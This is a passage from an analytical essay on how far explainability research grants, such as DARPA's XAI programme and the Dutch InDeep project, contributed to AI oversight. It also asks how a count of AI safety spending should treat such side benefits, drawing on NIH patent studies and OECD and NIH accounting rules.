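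The complaints give some support to the claim about speed. If newcomers spent months rebuilding methods that NLP researchers already had, people trained in those methods could have started further ahead. But they could have been trained without an explainability grant, and reading the papers might have been enough.

Saphra and Wiegreffe both write from the NLP side, which may affect their view of which side neglected the other, although they thank Olah and Nanda for discussing the paper with them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give a similar account and add that the clash eventually led to a productive exchange, but they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for the account of the clash, so it isn't independent confirmation.

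### Who drew them across?

Many NLP researchers later began calling their own work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe think students and money were major reasons. Prospective doctoral students were excited about the subject and looking for supervisors, and funders were looking for people to support. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and whose members often worry about AI, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability.

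These researchers already had the relevant skills in the late 2010s, but many of them adopted the label only after the newer community had attracted students and funding. If their earlier training had been enough to lead them into interpretability for oversight, more of them should have moved before the safety money arrived. The delay suggests that they moved because of the later safety funding.

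Some individual cases show signs of this pull. The ROME paper acknowledges an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, and Galke's foundation money is explicitly for safe language-model agents. In *Building Interpretable Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, a researcher asks donors to pay for a year at MIT on "mechanistic interpretability for AI safety". The applicant's recent paper was about a typical explainability approach, concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through concepts that people can name. The applicant now presents the next step as safety work.

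A forum post from around 2023, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, predicted that public interest would bring both money and academics into the field. Its evidence was that five faculty members at the University of Amsterdam had become interested, and its author said it was written quickly. The post shows that people expected this effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

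A safety funder in 2022 could hire an experienced interpretability researcher only because someone had already paid to train one. If an explainability grant paid for that training, it deserves part of the credit, as InDeep does for Sarti. But the safety funder also deserves a good deal of credit, and counting the full cost of both grants would credit them with more than they achieved together.

Researchers can also adopt a label without changing what they study. Someone who studies how models represent grammar, for example, might start calling the work mechanistic interpretability because students search for that phrase. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four meanings of "mechanistic", one of which covers all interpretability research. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, however, say that academics have not widely adopted the term. A count of researchers who use the label could therefore include many who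 do no work on oversight and miss others who do.

The communities do now work together more. Saphra, Wiegreffe and other NLP researchers wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad et al., 2026) with Barez, whose laboratory works on safety. They argue that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it helps people make concrete decisions, and note a growing concern that much of it has had little practical effect. If that concern is justified, even a researcher who moved into interpretability may not have contributed much to oversight.

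### Evidence from larger groups

Paper counts give some sense of the fields' relative size. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found that papers on "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024. Their search for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" found only 23 papers in 2024. That is certainly an undercount, because the database doesn't cover the blogs and forums where much of the work appeared, and some authors don't use the term.

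The difference in size still affects how to interpret figures on careers. If a large field sends 2% of its graduates into a small one, they could make up a big share of the small field's members. Tracking explainability graduates would then show that grants rarely train people for oversight, even if many oversight researchers had been trained on those grants. The share of graduates who go into oversight is more relevant for a count of spending, because the grants also paid for everyone who went elsewhere.

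Neither Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's paper counts nor Saphra's analysis of ICML citations can isolate the effect of explainability funding, because neither recorded who paid for the authors' training. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka counted papers by search term, and Saphra compared citations of vision and language conferences. Surveys of researchers' backgrounds and alumni records from programmes such as MATS would have the same weakness unless they included funding. Studies of co-authorship could show when the two communities began to work together, but data on each author's funding would have to come from another source.

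A more useful study would start with the grants and list every student whom DARPA XAI, InDeep and similar projects supported. Researchers could compare them with students from the same laboratories and years who, like Schwettmann, had general fellowships, and check how many in each group went on to work on oversight and how long it took them. If the two groups moved into oversight work at similar rates, the laboratory or the later job market probably mattered more than the explainability grant. The comparison would miss any benefit that a grant brought to the whole laboratory, including the students on fellowships.

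## How much would be missing without the grants?

Sarah Schwettmann did her MIT doctorate on a general science fellowship and now works on interpretability and monitoring. If an explainability grant had paid for the same doctorate, she would look like one of its successes, even though she evidently didn't need it. This is a recurring problem for the third premise of the spillover argument, that the grants made a difference. A grant's counterfactual contribution is the gap between what happened and what would have happened if the funder had spent the money on something else, and nobody can observe the latter.

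A grant deserves full credit for a result that nobody else would ever have found, but almost none if another group was about to publish the same thing. Many results probably fall in between, because someone else would have found them a few years later.

Suppose a grant pays for a method that comes into use in 2022 and goes out of use in 2032, when a better one arrives. Without the grant, another group would have published the method in 2024. The grant added two years to a useful life of ten, so it deserves credit for 20% of the method's benefit. If there was also a 30% chance that no other group would have found the method at all, the expected credit rises to 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 20% = 44%.

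This sum gives every year equal value, which is doubtful for oversight. The language models of 2022 were much less capable than today's, so having a method two years early may have done little good in itself. But if other researchers built on it, and their work also came two years early, some of the benefit extends to later models, which matter more.

Substitutes also reduce a method's counterfactual value. In one comparison, integrated gradients found three or four percentage points more of the most important attention heads than plain attribution patching did. Without integrated gradients, researchers could still have searched for circuits, but they would have found slightly fewer of those heads.

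The answer also depends on how much funding one imagines taking away. Suppose two groups, each paid by a different explainability grant, discover the same method in the same year. Either group would have found the method without the other's grant, so each grant seems to have made no difference, even though the method would be missing without both. Judging grants one at a time can therefore miss what they achieved together. A rediscovery counts against explainability funding as a whole only if the second group didn't also depend on such funding.

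### The strongest cases

ROME has the best-documented link to DARPA's explainability programme, but other researchers had already used activation patching by 2020. ROME brought the technique to more people, including Nanda.

Without ROME, Nanda might have found activation patching in an older paper, heard about it from a colleague or thought of it himself. He could also have missed it for a while, since mechanistic researchers often overlooked academic work on language models. A delay of a few months to two years seems plausible, but the people studying model internals full time at Anthropic would probably have thought of copying an activation from one run into another eventually.

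The ROME paper might also have been written without the XAI contract, which was one of its five sources of funding. Without the contract, the study might have been later or smaller, or might not have happened at all if the contract paid for most of the work. We can't tell which from the acknowledgements.

The grant probably affected how much research David Bau could do more than his choice of topic. He had already chosen his subject and had several other funders, so he would very likely have finished a doctorate on the internals of neural networks without it.

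Gabriele Sarti's case is stronger, because the Dutch InDeep grant created the doctoral post he held. But language processing was a popular field with many doctoral posts, and he could have taken another and still become an oversight researcher. If there was an even chance of that, InDeep accounts for half of one oversight researcher so far, from about €2 million and seven doctoral students.

Probing and steering have the clearest uses in oversight, but they are also the least likely to have depended on any particular grant, since several groups could have developed either one. Companies such as Google and OpenAI were also studying neural networks in these ways with their own money. In each case, someone other than an explainability funder was in a position to support the work, though this doesn't prove that the grants were useless.

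### Leech's model of unlabelled safety work

Looking at cases one by one could miss many small contributions. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to estimate them all at once in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He argued that the usual counts of people working on AI safety were too low because they left out academics working on related problems for other reasons.

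Leech compared these academics with the dedicated safety field, much of which had grown up around effective altruism. By "AI safety" he meant anything that helps people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system with very advanced abilities. His argument needs some overlap between present research and that problem, and he gave two versions of what he called the mid-term safety hypothesis:

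- **Weak form.** Some of the research that people do on today's systems will carry over to AGI alignment, which means getting such a system to act in line with human-friendly goals.
- **Very weak form.** Some of this research will probably be useful for AGI alignment, even if no technique transfers directly. It might build up the field, for example, or convince sceptics that the problem is real.

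An attribution method that researchers later use on a dangerous model would be evidence for the weak form. A student who learns to study language models on an explainability grant and then moves to oversight would be evidence for only the very weak form, unless the student also uses the techniques in oversight work.

To estimate the relevant share of academic AI research, Leech used this formula:

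SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the share of academic AI work that is relevant to long-term safety.
- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, meaning what systems can do.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

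The first term covers capabilities research that happens to help with safety, and the second covers research on making present systems safe. Both include SL, so the whole estimate depends on it. Leech accepted that if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems, the relevance of academic work would be close to zero.

He then multiplied SR by the number of computer scientists working on AI in universities, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000. Finally, he discounted the result by 80%, assuming that a unit of adjacent academic work achieves a fifth as much as a unit of work aimed explicitly at AGI. He considered this discount very high and chose it to keep the estimate conservative.

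As an invented example, if C is 80%, S is 5%, CS is 10% and SL is 20%, then SR is 1.6% + 1% = 2.6%. In a field of 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 2,340 people, or 468 dedicated researchers after the discount. The field is so large that even this small share exceeds both of Leech's counts: 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, since late 2018, and about 110 AI researchers in a review of safety work from 2019.

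Leech warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs, and in a later comment he judged that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". The model also estimates how much relevant work academics do, not how much of that work would disappear if a funder withdrew. It is therefore better evidence of whether academic research is useful for safety than of whether any grant made a difference.

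### What the commenters disputed

A commenter called Buck thought the discount should be bigger. Buck argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with its core problems. Buck thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions, and guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

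In the invented example, Buck's 70% implies a far larger discount. If 110 dedicated researchers do 70% of the valuable work, the 2,340 academics together do as much as 47 dedicated researchers. Each academic then counts for about 2% of a dedicated researcher, a discount of 98%. Another commenter, who signed as Vojta, thought that working without the right motive might reduce useful output by only 10% but wouldn't be too surprised if it were 98%. Using a 98% discount instead of Leech's 80% cuts the estimate to a tenth, and neither figure is based on measurements.

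Buck also questioned Leech's examples of academic contributions, such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. Buck counted nine over two decades, while Leech himself credited the dedicated field with two more significant contributions in 2019 alone. Leech answered that he hadn't searched systematically, and that if even he could think of nine, there were probably many more. He agreed that weighting work by its value would be better than counting people, which he had done only because it was easier. He suggested that they might really disagree about how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment, since he had assumed they transfer fairly well.

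Ben Todd raised a different problem, which is that most causes benefit from research done for other purposes. Counting such research only for AI safety would make AI safety look less neglected, relative to other causes, than it is. Another commenter said much the same was true of almost any field. A huge academic field studies animals, and some of its findings bear on which animals can suffer, but it would be strange to conclude that animal welfare is not neglected.

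Leech conceded that if every cause benefited to the same degree, their ranking would stay the same. But he thought the absolute amount still mattered, because people in AI safety need to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to join them. That is a good answer to Todd, whose point was about comparing causes, but it is less convincing against the animal welfare example. A campaigner planning next year's work might want to know what zoologists are learning and still have no reason to count zoology budgets as animal welfare spending.

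In his post, Leech called transparency the most obvious case of research that serves capabilities, short-term safety and alignment together, and said it was a core part of 6 of 11 alignment proposals in a recent summary. But a commenter named Dan, who was helping hospitals deploy AI for radiology, believed that over 90% of explainability research did very little to show how models work. He thought most of it aimed to increase users' trust without checking whether they ought to trust the system. Leech agreed that confusing trust with trustworthiness was harmful, and added that he tended to ignore explainable AI (XAI). So although Leech made the broad case for counting academic work, he didn't seem to expect much from explainability in particular.

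Dan also reported intense pressure on companies to make their models explainable, partly because of European data protection law. If he was right, companies would have paid for some of this research without any government grant.

### Spillovers between diseases

Leech thought the question of how often scientists solve a problem by accident deserved its own post. Economists have come closest to answering it in medicine. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat, 2019) measured how grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) affected patents by drug and biotechnology companies, including patents for diseases the grants weren't meant to address.

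The NIH may favour promising areas, where companies would have filed more patents even without the grants. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by using the NIH's funding rule. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each institute, which usually covers one disease or part of the body, funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are much like those just below it, so it is largely luck whether a research area gets a few more of these borderline grants than expected.

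For instance, if ten of an area's applications fall close to the funding line, about five should succeed. If seven succeed, the area has a windfall of two grants. The researchers compared later patents in areas with larger and smaller windfalls. Windfalls in one year didn't predict an area's funding in the year before or after, which supports treating them as chance.

An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 additional company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Azoulay and colleagues also estimated 1.4 additional patents in the same disease area and 2.2 in other disease areas, but they estimated each figure separately, so the two don't add up to 2.7. The standard error on the 2.7 is about 1.4, so the true number could be close to zero or nearly twice as high, though the study's other methods gave similar or slightly larger figures.

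Unlike evidence from citations, these estimates address what would have happened without the grants. Besides patents that cite NIH-funded papers, the researchers counted all company patents in related areas. If the NIH had only paid for research that companies would otherwise have done, this total would not have risen. It rose by slightly more than the number of patents citing the funded research, so the public money doesn't seem to have replaced private research on balance.

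A related study found that a grant's stated focus made only a small difference to its usefulness for patents. About 35% of disease-oriented grants led to patents, compared with 30% of the others, according to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), a news release from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *NIH Grants Lead to Overwhelming Number of Private Sector Biomedical Patents*, in the magazine Pharmacy Times, reports that of 365,380 grants from 1980 to 2007, just over 8% produced a patent directly, while 31% produced research that patents cited. Counting only direct patents would therefore have missed most of the connections, though a citation doesn't prove that the patent needed the research.

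### Working backwards from successes

Two older American studies traced successful technologies back to the research behind them. They reached nearly opposite conclusions about research done for other purposes.

The US Department of Defense examined 20 weapon systems and other major equipment in Project Hindsight. Teams of specialists looked for what was new in each system compared with its predecessor, then traced every innovation back to "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes 710 events. The department had directly or indirectly supported the work behind 95% of the knowledge it used. Going by their share of research spending, industry and other agencies might have supplied about 40%.

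In a 1967 *Science* article, Sherwin and Isenson, who led the project, classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% came from undirected science, which researchers pursue without a particular problem to solve. These results favour Buck's side, since almost all the useful work came from people trying to meet a defence need.

But the study covered only research since the Second World War, left out the science that the old and new systems shared, and gave each team about three months per system. Some undirected research took 20 years or more to be used in a weapon. Sherwin and Isenson said that their results didn't call into question the value of undirected research over 50 years or more. The final report also credits basic research with educating people who later became inventors, a kind of contribution that a list of events misses.

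Scientists attacked Hindsight at the time. The news report *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* adds that federal officials considering a similar study doubted that Hindsight was directly relevant to the usefulness of basic research in general.

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps worried that the government would apply this lesson from weapons to medicine. In 1976 they published their own study, which Grant, Green and Mason (2003) describe in *From Bedside to Bench*. Comroe and Dripps asked specialists to choose the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine, then picked out 529 articles they considered essential to those advances. They classified 62% of the articles as basic research. More relevant to spillovers, 41% were not concerned with a clinical problem when they were written.

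The medical editor Richard Smith called this study unscientific in *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (1987). Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies but couldn't, because they had no consistent way to decide which knowledge was essential. For example, doctors had known for some time that giving steroids before a premature birth could help the baby, but they adopted the treatment widely only after a statistical analysis combined earlier trials. That arguably makes the statistical method essential too, and there is no obvious limit to what else would count.

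Grant and colleagues instead followed citations back through four generations of articles. By this measure, between 2% and 21% of the research behind five advances was basic, compared with Comroe and Dripps's 62%. Grant's team warned against reading too much into the result, because the two studies used very different methods. The gap suggests that when researchers trace successes backwards, the answer depends heavily on how they choose and classify the papers. Integrated gradients has the same problem, since one could credit a 2017 paper, a 1974 method for sharing costs, or calculus.

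### What carries over to AI

The NIH study makes the spillover argument more believable in general, because it found that research for one purpose can help another without merely replacing private work. But its figure of 2.2 patents covers all other disease areas together, while the spillover argument needs explainability research to help one particular purpose, oversight. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres. If the 2.2 patents were spread evenly over the other 26, each would get fewer than 0.1, compared with 1.4 for the disease the grant targeted. Oversight is closely related to explainability, so it should benefit more than an average disease would, but nobody has measured how much more.

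Diseases also share a lot of underlying biology, so a study of cell division may matter for cancer, ageing and healing. Explainability and oversight both involve studying a model's internals, but a grant that tests how analysts respond to different displays does little to help someone looking for concealed faults.

The finding about private research may not carry over either. Drug companies might leave early-stage research to the government because the commercial payoff is distant. AI companies, however, have been doing interpretability research themselves and publishing some of it, so a public grant is more likely to pay for work a company would have done anyway, or for people a company would have hired.

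Researchers couldn't simply repeat the NIH analysis on DARPA's XAI programme, either. The analysis depended on more than 14,000 observations of research areas and a long record of borderline applications, whereas XAI had eleven teams building models and interfaces. They would also need an outcome to count in place of patents. Published audits might serve, but there are still very few, and most come from companies auditing their own models.

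Project Hindsight found that basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to appear in a weapon system. XAI began in 2017, so a similar delay would put the first results around 2026, which is one reason for patience. But AI research usually moves faster. Nanda started on attribution patching in the same year that ROME appeared, and newer methods already outperform EAP-IG on the main benchmark for finding circuits. A long delay is less promising in AI, where a method may be out of date before anyone finds a new use for it.

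The Hindsight study may also be a poor model for such a young field. The US National Science Foundation's rival study, TRACES, looked at more recent technologies, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder. *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2019) suggests that a wholly new technology is likely to have closer origins in basic science than an established type of weapon. If so, oversight might draw more than missiles did on research done for other reasons.

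### The credit for a $100 million programme

A rough estimate of what would be missing is a programme's budget multiplied by three uncertain shares: the share spent on studying model internals, the share of that work later used in oversight, and the share of the used work that wouldn't exist without the grants. The percentages here are illustrative.

| Step | Cautious case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|
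| Programme budget | $100 million | $100 million |
| Spent on model internals | 30%, or $30 million | 50%, or $50 million |
| Of that, later used in oversight | 10%, or $3 million | 40%, or $20 million |
| Of that, counterfactual | 30%, or $0.9 million | 60%, or $12 million |

The credit is 0.9% of the budget in one case and 12% in the other, about thirteen times as much. The biggest source of the difference is the share used in oversight, which accounts for a factor of four. DARPA's budget documents show roughly $73.4 million for XAI, so the credit would be about $0.7 million in the first case and $8.8 million in the second.

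DARPA's record fits the cautious case better. In the generous case, overseers use the results of 20% of the programme's spending. If XAI's eleven model-building teams had split the whole budget equally, each would have received about 9%, so overseers would have to be using everything two teams produced and some of a third team's work. The documented use is much smaller and comes mainly from the one contract behind ROME. In the cautious case, overseers use the results of 3% of the spending, which is about a third of one team's work.

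The final percentage is easy to set too high because it must cover the methods that proved useful, which other researchers had the most reason to look for. If a technique solves a problem that many people have, somebody else will probably find it soon. An obscure technique may depend entirely on its grant, but it may also never help anyone.

The calculation also leaves out training, which could raise the credit. One of InDeep's seven doctoral students moved into oversight. If each student cost the same and this one had an even chance of moving anyway, the credit is 1/7 × 50%, or about 7% of the money spent on doctoral training. That is more than the credit for methods in the cautious case. But InDeep is the best-documented success, so its rate is probably higher than a typical grant's.

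### When one method is worth more than it cost

All of these figures divide up costs, which in effect treats every dollar spent on a useful method as doing equal good. That is rarely true of research. Hindsight's count of events relied on a similar assumption. *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* points out that one of the few events Hindsight attributed to basic science was the invention of the transistor. The transistor made modern computers possible and changed how engineers built weapons, but it had the same weight in the count as a minor improvement to a single component.

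Drug patents are similarly uneven. Azoulay and colleagues estimated that each $10 million of funding led to 2.7 additional patents, of which only about 0.05 were connected with an approved drug. But drugs approved in the early 1990s had average lifetime sales of around $3.5 billion. Even after dividing each drug's sales among about eight patents, the researchers estimated that every $10 million of funding returned $23.4 million in sales, all from the small share of patents connected with approved drugs.

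Suppose that $1 million of the $3 million in the cautious case paid for a method that eventually saves overseers $40 million worth of work. With the same 30% counterfactual share, its expected benefit is $12 million, but the cost calculation counts it as $0.3 million. One such method could make a mostly irrelevant programme a good investment for safety, even if everything else the programme funded failed.

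A commenter on Leech's post gave a reason this could happen. Some parts of safety research can substitute for one another, but others are all necessary, so a gap in one of those holds back the rest. A cheap method that fills such a gap could be worth far more than its share of any budget. No one has yet shown that an explainability grant paid for such a method. Nanda's 30,000-fold speed-up might qualify, but the grant is connected to it only through ROME, and can be credited only with the time Nanda would have needed to learn about activation patching some other way.

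## How should a count of AI safety spending treat side benefits?

In the earlier example, an imagined $1 million grant funds a method that saves overseers $40 million worth of work. Someone adding up AI safety spending could record the grant as zero, because its funder only wanted to help users, or as $1 million, because the money ended up helping safety. They couldn't record it as $40 million, because nobody spent that much, but that is the figure that matters for judging how much good the grant did.

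The argument for counting explainability funding relies on confusing the amount people spent to make AI safe with the amount of safety that all spending produced. Spillovers are part of the safety produced, but they don't change the amount spent to make AI safe, because the funder wasn't paying for them. They count toward a spending total only if whoever compiles it adopts a rule that includes them. So someone could accept every claim about ROME and Gabriele Sarti and still consistently leave explainability grants out of the total.

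Safety spending and safety benefits needn't move together. A government could double its safety budget and get no benefit, or cut the budget in a year when unrelated research produced a useful auditing tool. Statisticians who track research, climate aid and medicine have faced the same problem for decades and have documented how they handle it.

### Research budgets

The *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out how governments should report their research spending. It lists 14 objectives for public research, including health, energy and defence, but not AI safety.

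The manual distinguishes a project's objective from its content. In its example, a defence ministry funds research on fuel cells, which is energy research in content, to provide power in remote, hostile places. The OECD recommends classifying projects by their main objective, so the whole cost counts as defence research. Its reasons are that the objective reveals more about government policy, and that statisticians are unlikely to learn it from the people who do the research.

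The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2002* (2002) gives an example closer to the explainability dispute, in which a government funds research on how potential chemical weapons affect the human body. The research is about human health, and a doctor who treats poisoning might find the results very useful, but the money is still for defence.

Some projects have several aims from the start. A government might back a new aircraft mainly for military reasons while also hoping for export sales and spin-offs to civil aviation. In international reports, all of that money counts as defence, so even spillovers the government hoped for don't affect the main figures. Countries can also record secondary objectives, which lets them check how much a comparison depends on the classification. The OECD warns that users of the secondary figures may forget that the same money can appear under two objectives. The main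 figures avoid this double counting because each project has only one main objective.

The 2002 edition also has a rule for spillovers, which it calls "indirect spin-off". If someone reworks the results of research to serve a different objective, the credit goes to "the objective to which the subsequent R&D is oriented". This most naturally means that the later project counts under the new objective and the earlier one stays under its original objective. EAP-IG would then count as research on model internals, while the cost of developing integrated gradients would still count under its original objective.

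A defender of the spillover argument could read the wording to mean that the earlier project's cost should be reclassified too. That reading would require statisticians to keep reclassifying spending in old budgets, because governments vote on a research budget before anyone has reworked the results. The OECD left the rule out of the 2015 chapter on government budgets.

### Climate aid

The OECD also asks aid donors to score their projects for environmental aims. It calls the scores for biodiversity, desertification and the two kinds of climate work "Rio markers". The climate markers cover mitigation, which means limiting greenhouse gases, and adaptation, which means coping with the effects of climate change. According to the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for the officials who do the scoring, there are three possible scores:

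- 2 ("principal") if the donor would not have paid for the project without this aim.
- 1 ("significant") if the project documents state the aim and the donor shaped the project to serve it, but had another main reason for paying.
- 0 ("not targeted") if the donor considered the aim and the project doesn't pursue it in any significant way.

Unplanned benefits score 0. The OECD tells officials to go by a project's stated purpose and not primarily by its results or "possible positive side-effects". For instance, a project to help clinics cope with the extra malaria that climate change will bring can have the adaptation marker. A malaria treatment project that doesn't mention climate change can't have it, even if it pays for the same nurses and drugs and saves the same number of people.

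Under this system, an explainability grant would score 1 for safety if its proposal included, for example, a plan to test whether auditors could use the method to find concealed faults. The "extra credit" DARPA offered for correctable systems came closest to this, but it was meant for users, so even that is a weak case for a score of 1.

A project can have several markers, so the OECD tells people not to add up the totals for each marker. If donors spend $60 million on projects marked for mitigation and $50 million on projects marked for adaptation, and both figures include the same $20 million for projects with both markers, the climate total is $90 million, not $110 million.

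The markers apply to a project's full cost, even when the score is only 1. This exaggerates how much money went to a secondary aim, and the OECD calls the markers descriptive rather than strictly quantitative. Some countries therefore scale the figures down. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Guidance on the Application of Rio Markers in Danish Development Cooperation* converts the three scores into 0%, 50% and 100% of the budget, so a €1 million project with a secondary climate aim counts as €500,000. The 50% is a convention, and would be the same for a project that spent a tenth of its money on climate adaptation and one that spent most of it.

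These choices also affect reporting outside the OECD's own database. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* reports that 18 of the 23 respondents to a 2022 survey based their submissions to the United Nations climate convention on the markers.

When a system relies on stated aims, people have an incentive to state fashionable ones. The OECD tries to limit this by flagging projects whose titles and descriptions don't show a clear link to the aim. It also advises officials that a vague declaration of intent usually isn't enough for a score of 1. A count of AI safety spending would need a similar safeguard, because applicants can easily add a sentence about the dangers of advanced AI.

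### Medical research

The NIH categorizes its spending mostly by the content of the projects it funds. Its *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) gives annual spending in 332 overlapping categories. Experts define each category with a list of terms, and software searches the descriptions of funded projects for those terms.

The NIH counts a grant in full in every category it falls into. It gives the example of an imaginary project called "Depression in older men with diabetes", which would appear under depression, ageing, mental health and diabetes. If the project cost $1 million, adding up those four categories would count it as $4 million. The NIH judged that it couldn't divide costs between categories accurately and uniformly, so it tells readers that the categories don't add up to its budget.

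The NIH counts basic research towards a category only if it is "directly and closely related" to it. Its example is research on the blood-brain barrier, the lining that controls which substances pass from the blood into the brain. This work affects drug delivery, cancer treatment and research on infections, but a project on the barrier might not appear in every category whose treatments drew on it. In this fairly close parallel to explainability research, the NIH acknowledges the spillover but doesn't count it.

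The NIH makes an exception for the category "Drug Abuse", where it counts everything that its National Institute on Drug Abuse spends and nothing else, in line with the requirements of the White House drug policy office. The same approach to AI safety would count the budgets of dedicated safety institutes and ignore all other funders. This total would be easy to calculate, but it would miss a university grant for interpretability even if the funder's only aim was to oversee advanced models.

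The NIH's reporting also shows that a change in counting method can look like a change in spending. In 2025 the agency changed how it reports some funding sources to reduce double counting, and NIH (2026) cautions that some of the resulting figures reflect the new method rather than actual decreases. A count of AI safety spending would be especially prone to this problem if its treatment of explainability changed, since interpretability made up about a third of the papers in Toner and Acharya's count.

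### Four rules for AI safety

These systems suggest four ways to treat explainability grants.

The purpose rule counts a grant as safety spending only if safety was its stated aim. This is close to the Frascati approach and to the "principal" score for climate aid. Spending under Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) clearly qualifies. The charity expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, and it told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to specific dangers, such as AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. All the resulting grants would count, including those that failed.

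The rule requires a decision about whose purpose matters. The OECD uses the funder's, but acknowledges that researchers may see a project's objectives quite differently. For example, a student on an explainability grant might care only about preventing AI catastrophes. The funder's purpose is the better choice for a count of spending because the funder decided where the money went.

The content rule counts a grant if it funds a safety-relevant kind of research, whatever the aim. The NIH and ETO both roughly follow this rule. ETO adds a useful safeguard by requiring a paper's main subject to qualify, so a short "impact assessment" in an otherwise irrelevant paper isn't enough.

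The fractional rule counts a share of each grant, based on the grant's estimated contribution to safety. Denmark's 50% is also a fraction, but it is based on the project's aims. The spillover argument requires fractions based on what a grant achieved, which are much harder to estimate.

The last option is to apply the purpose rule and list closely related research on a separate line, without adding the two together. Energy research offers a precedent. The main OECD figures count only research whose objective is energy, while the International Energy Agency publishes a broader series, which includes fuel cells as a subject and lists large demonstration projects separately. The OECD warns readers not to confuse the two series.

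Estimates of the NSF's annual spending on trustworthy AI can differ about sevenfold depending on which awards are counted. According to the Federation of American Scientists, programmes devoted to trustworthy AI received around $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million for AI research. But 10–15% of the AI money in its sample went to awards whose main focus was trustworthy AI, which would be $80 million to $120 million a year across the agency. Including awards with at least a partial focus on it raises the share to about 18%, or $144 million. These figures cover fairness and privacy too, so they aren't totals for AI safety in the narrow sense.

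### Four grants of $10 million

The differences are easier to see with four invented grants, each for $10 million:

- One pays for software that explains to loan applicants why a bank turned them down.
- One pays for a study of individual units inside neural networks. The funder's programme is about explainability, and the proposal doesn't mention oversight.
- One improves general software for training neural networks, which safety researchers use along with everyone else.
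- One pays for interpretability research intended to help people oversee advanced models, but the researchers find nothing useful.

The table shows how much of each grant would count, in millions of dollars. The fractional column assumes full credit for the oversight grant and 10% for each of the others.

| Grant | Purpose rule | Content rule | Fractional rule | Separate line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
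| Loan refusals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Units inside networks | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10, as related research |
| Training software | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Oversight, no useful result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10, as safety |
| **Total** | **10** | **20** | **13** | **10 safety, 10 related** |

The purpose rule counts only the failed grant, because that money was meant to make AI safe. This may seem perverse, but research often fails. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that interpretability had found few practical uses so far and had rarely outperformed methods that treat a model as a black box, but it still offered to fund more.

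The content rule gives a total of $20 million under a narrow definition of safety-relevant research, which covers work on the internals of models but not explanations for customers. Under ETO's broader definition, the loan grant would also count, and the total would be $30 million. Someone who chooses the content rule therefore still has to decide what counts as safety, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

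The $13 million compromise has two problems. The first is that it applies the same guess, 10%, to three very different grants. The study of units is far more likely to help overseers than the loan software is. Under the illustrative percentages from the estimate for a $100 million programme, research on model internals would get 3% credit in the cautious case and 24% in the generous one, or $0.3 million to $2.4 million for the study of units alone.

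The other, more serious problem is that three of the grants get credit for what they achieved, while the oversight grant gets credit for what it was meant to achieve. If every grant's share depends on its results, the oversight grant should count for nothing, or for very little if its failure showed other researchers which approaches to avoid. The total would then be about $3 million. Alternatively, the shares could reflect what each grant could be expected to achieve when the funder approved it. If the oversight grant had an expected contribution of 50%, it would count for $5 million and the total would be $8 million.

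Both of these totals are below the $10 million that the purpose rule gives. Counting grants that aimed at safety but failed, as well as grants that had other aims but helped safety, can only raise a total. The $13 million is therefore neither an amount that anyone spent on safety nor an estimate of how much safety the four grants produced.

### Where to stop

Opponents worry that counting spillovers would admit nearly all of computer science, and the training software shows why. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex to the Frascati Manual, describes software as a general-purpose technology that ranks high among contributors to research. Almost any research group depends on software, including groups that study AI oversight.

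Counting only a fraction of a budget doesn't solve this problem, because a small share of a very large budget can still be a lot of money. If just 1% of NSF's nearly $800 million for AI research counted as a side benefit to safety, it would add about $8 million a year. That is half of what the agency seems to spend on interpretability and explainability, and it would come mostly from projects with no particular connection to safety. The Federation of American Scientists avoided the problem by putting resources useful to AI research in general, such as university computing clusters, in the category for improving AI's capabilities.

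Defenders can reply that they would count only research with a direct link to oversight, as the NIH does with diseases. That would include the study of units and exclude the software. This is a reasonable limit, but it changes the argument. The software might well save safety researchers more time than the study of units does, so a rule based on the size of the benefit would favour the software. Someone who prefers the study of units because it resembles oversight research is using the content rule, and doesn't need to prove any spillover.

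### Useful work that disappears from view

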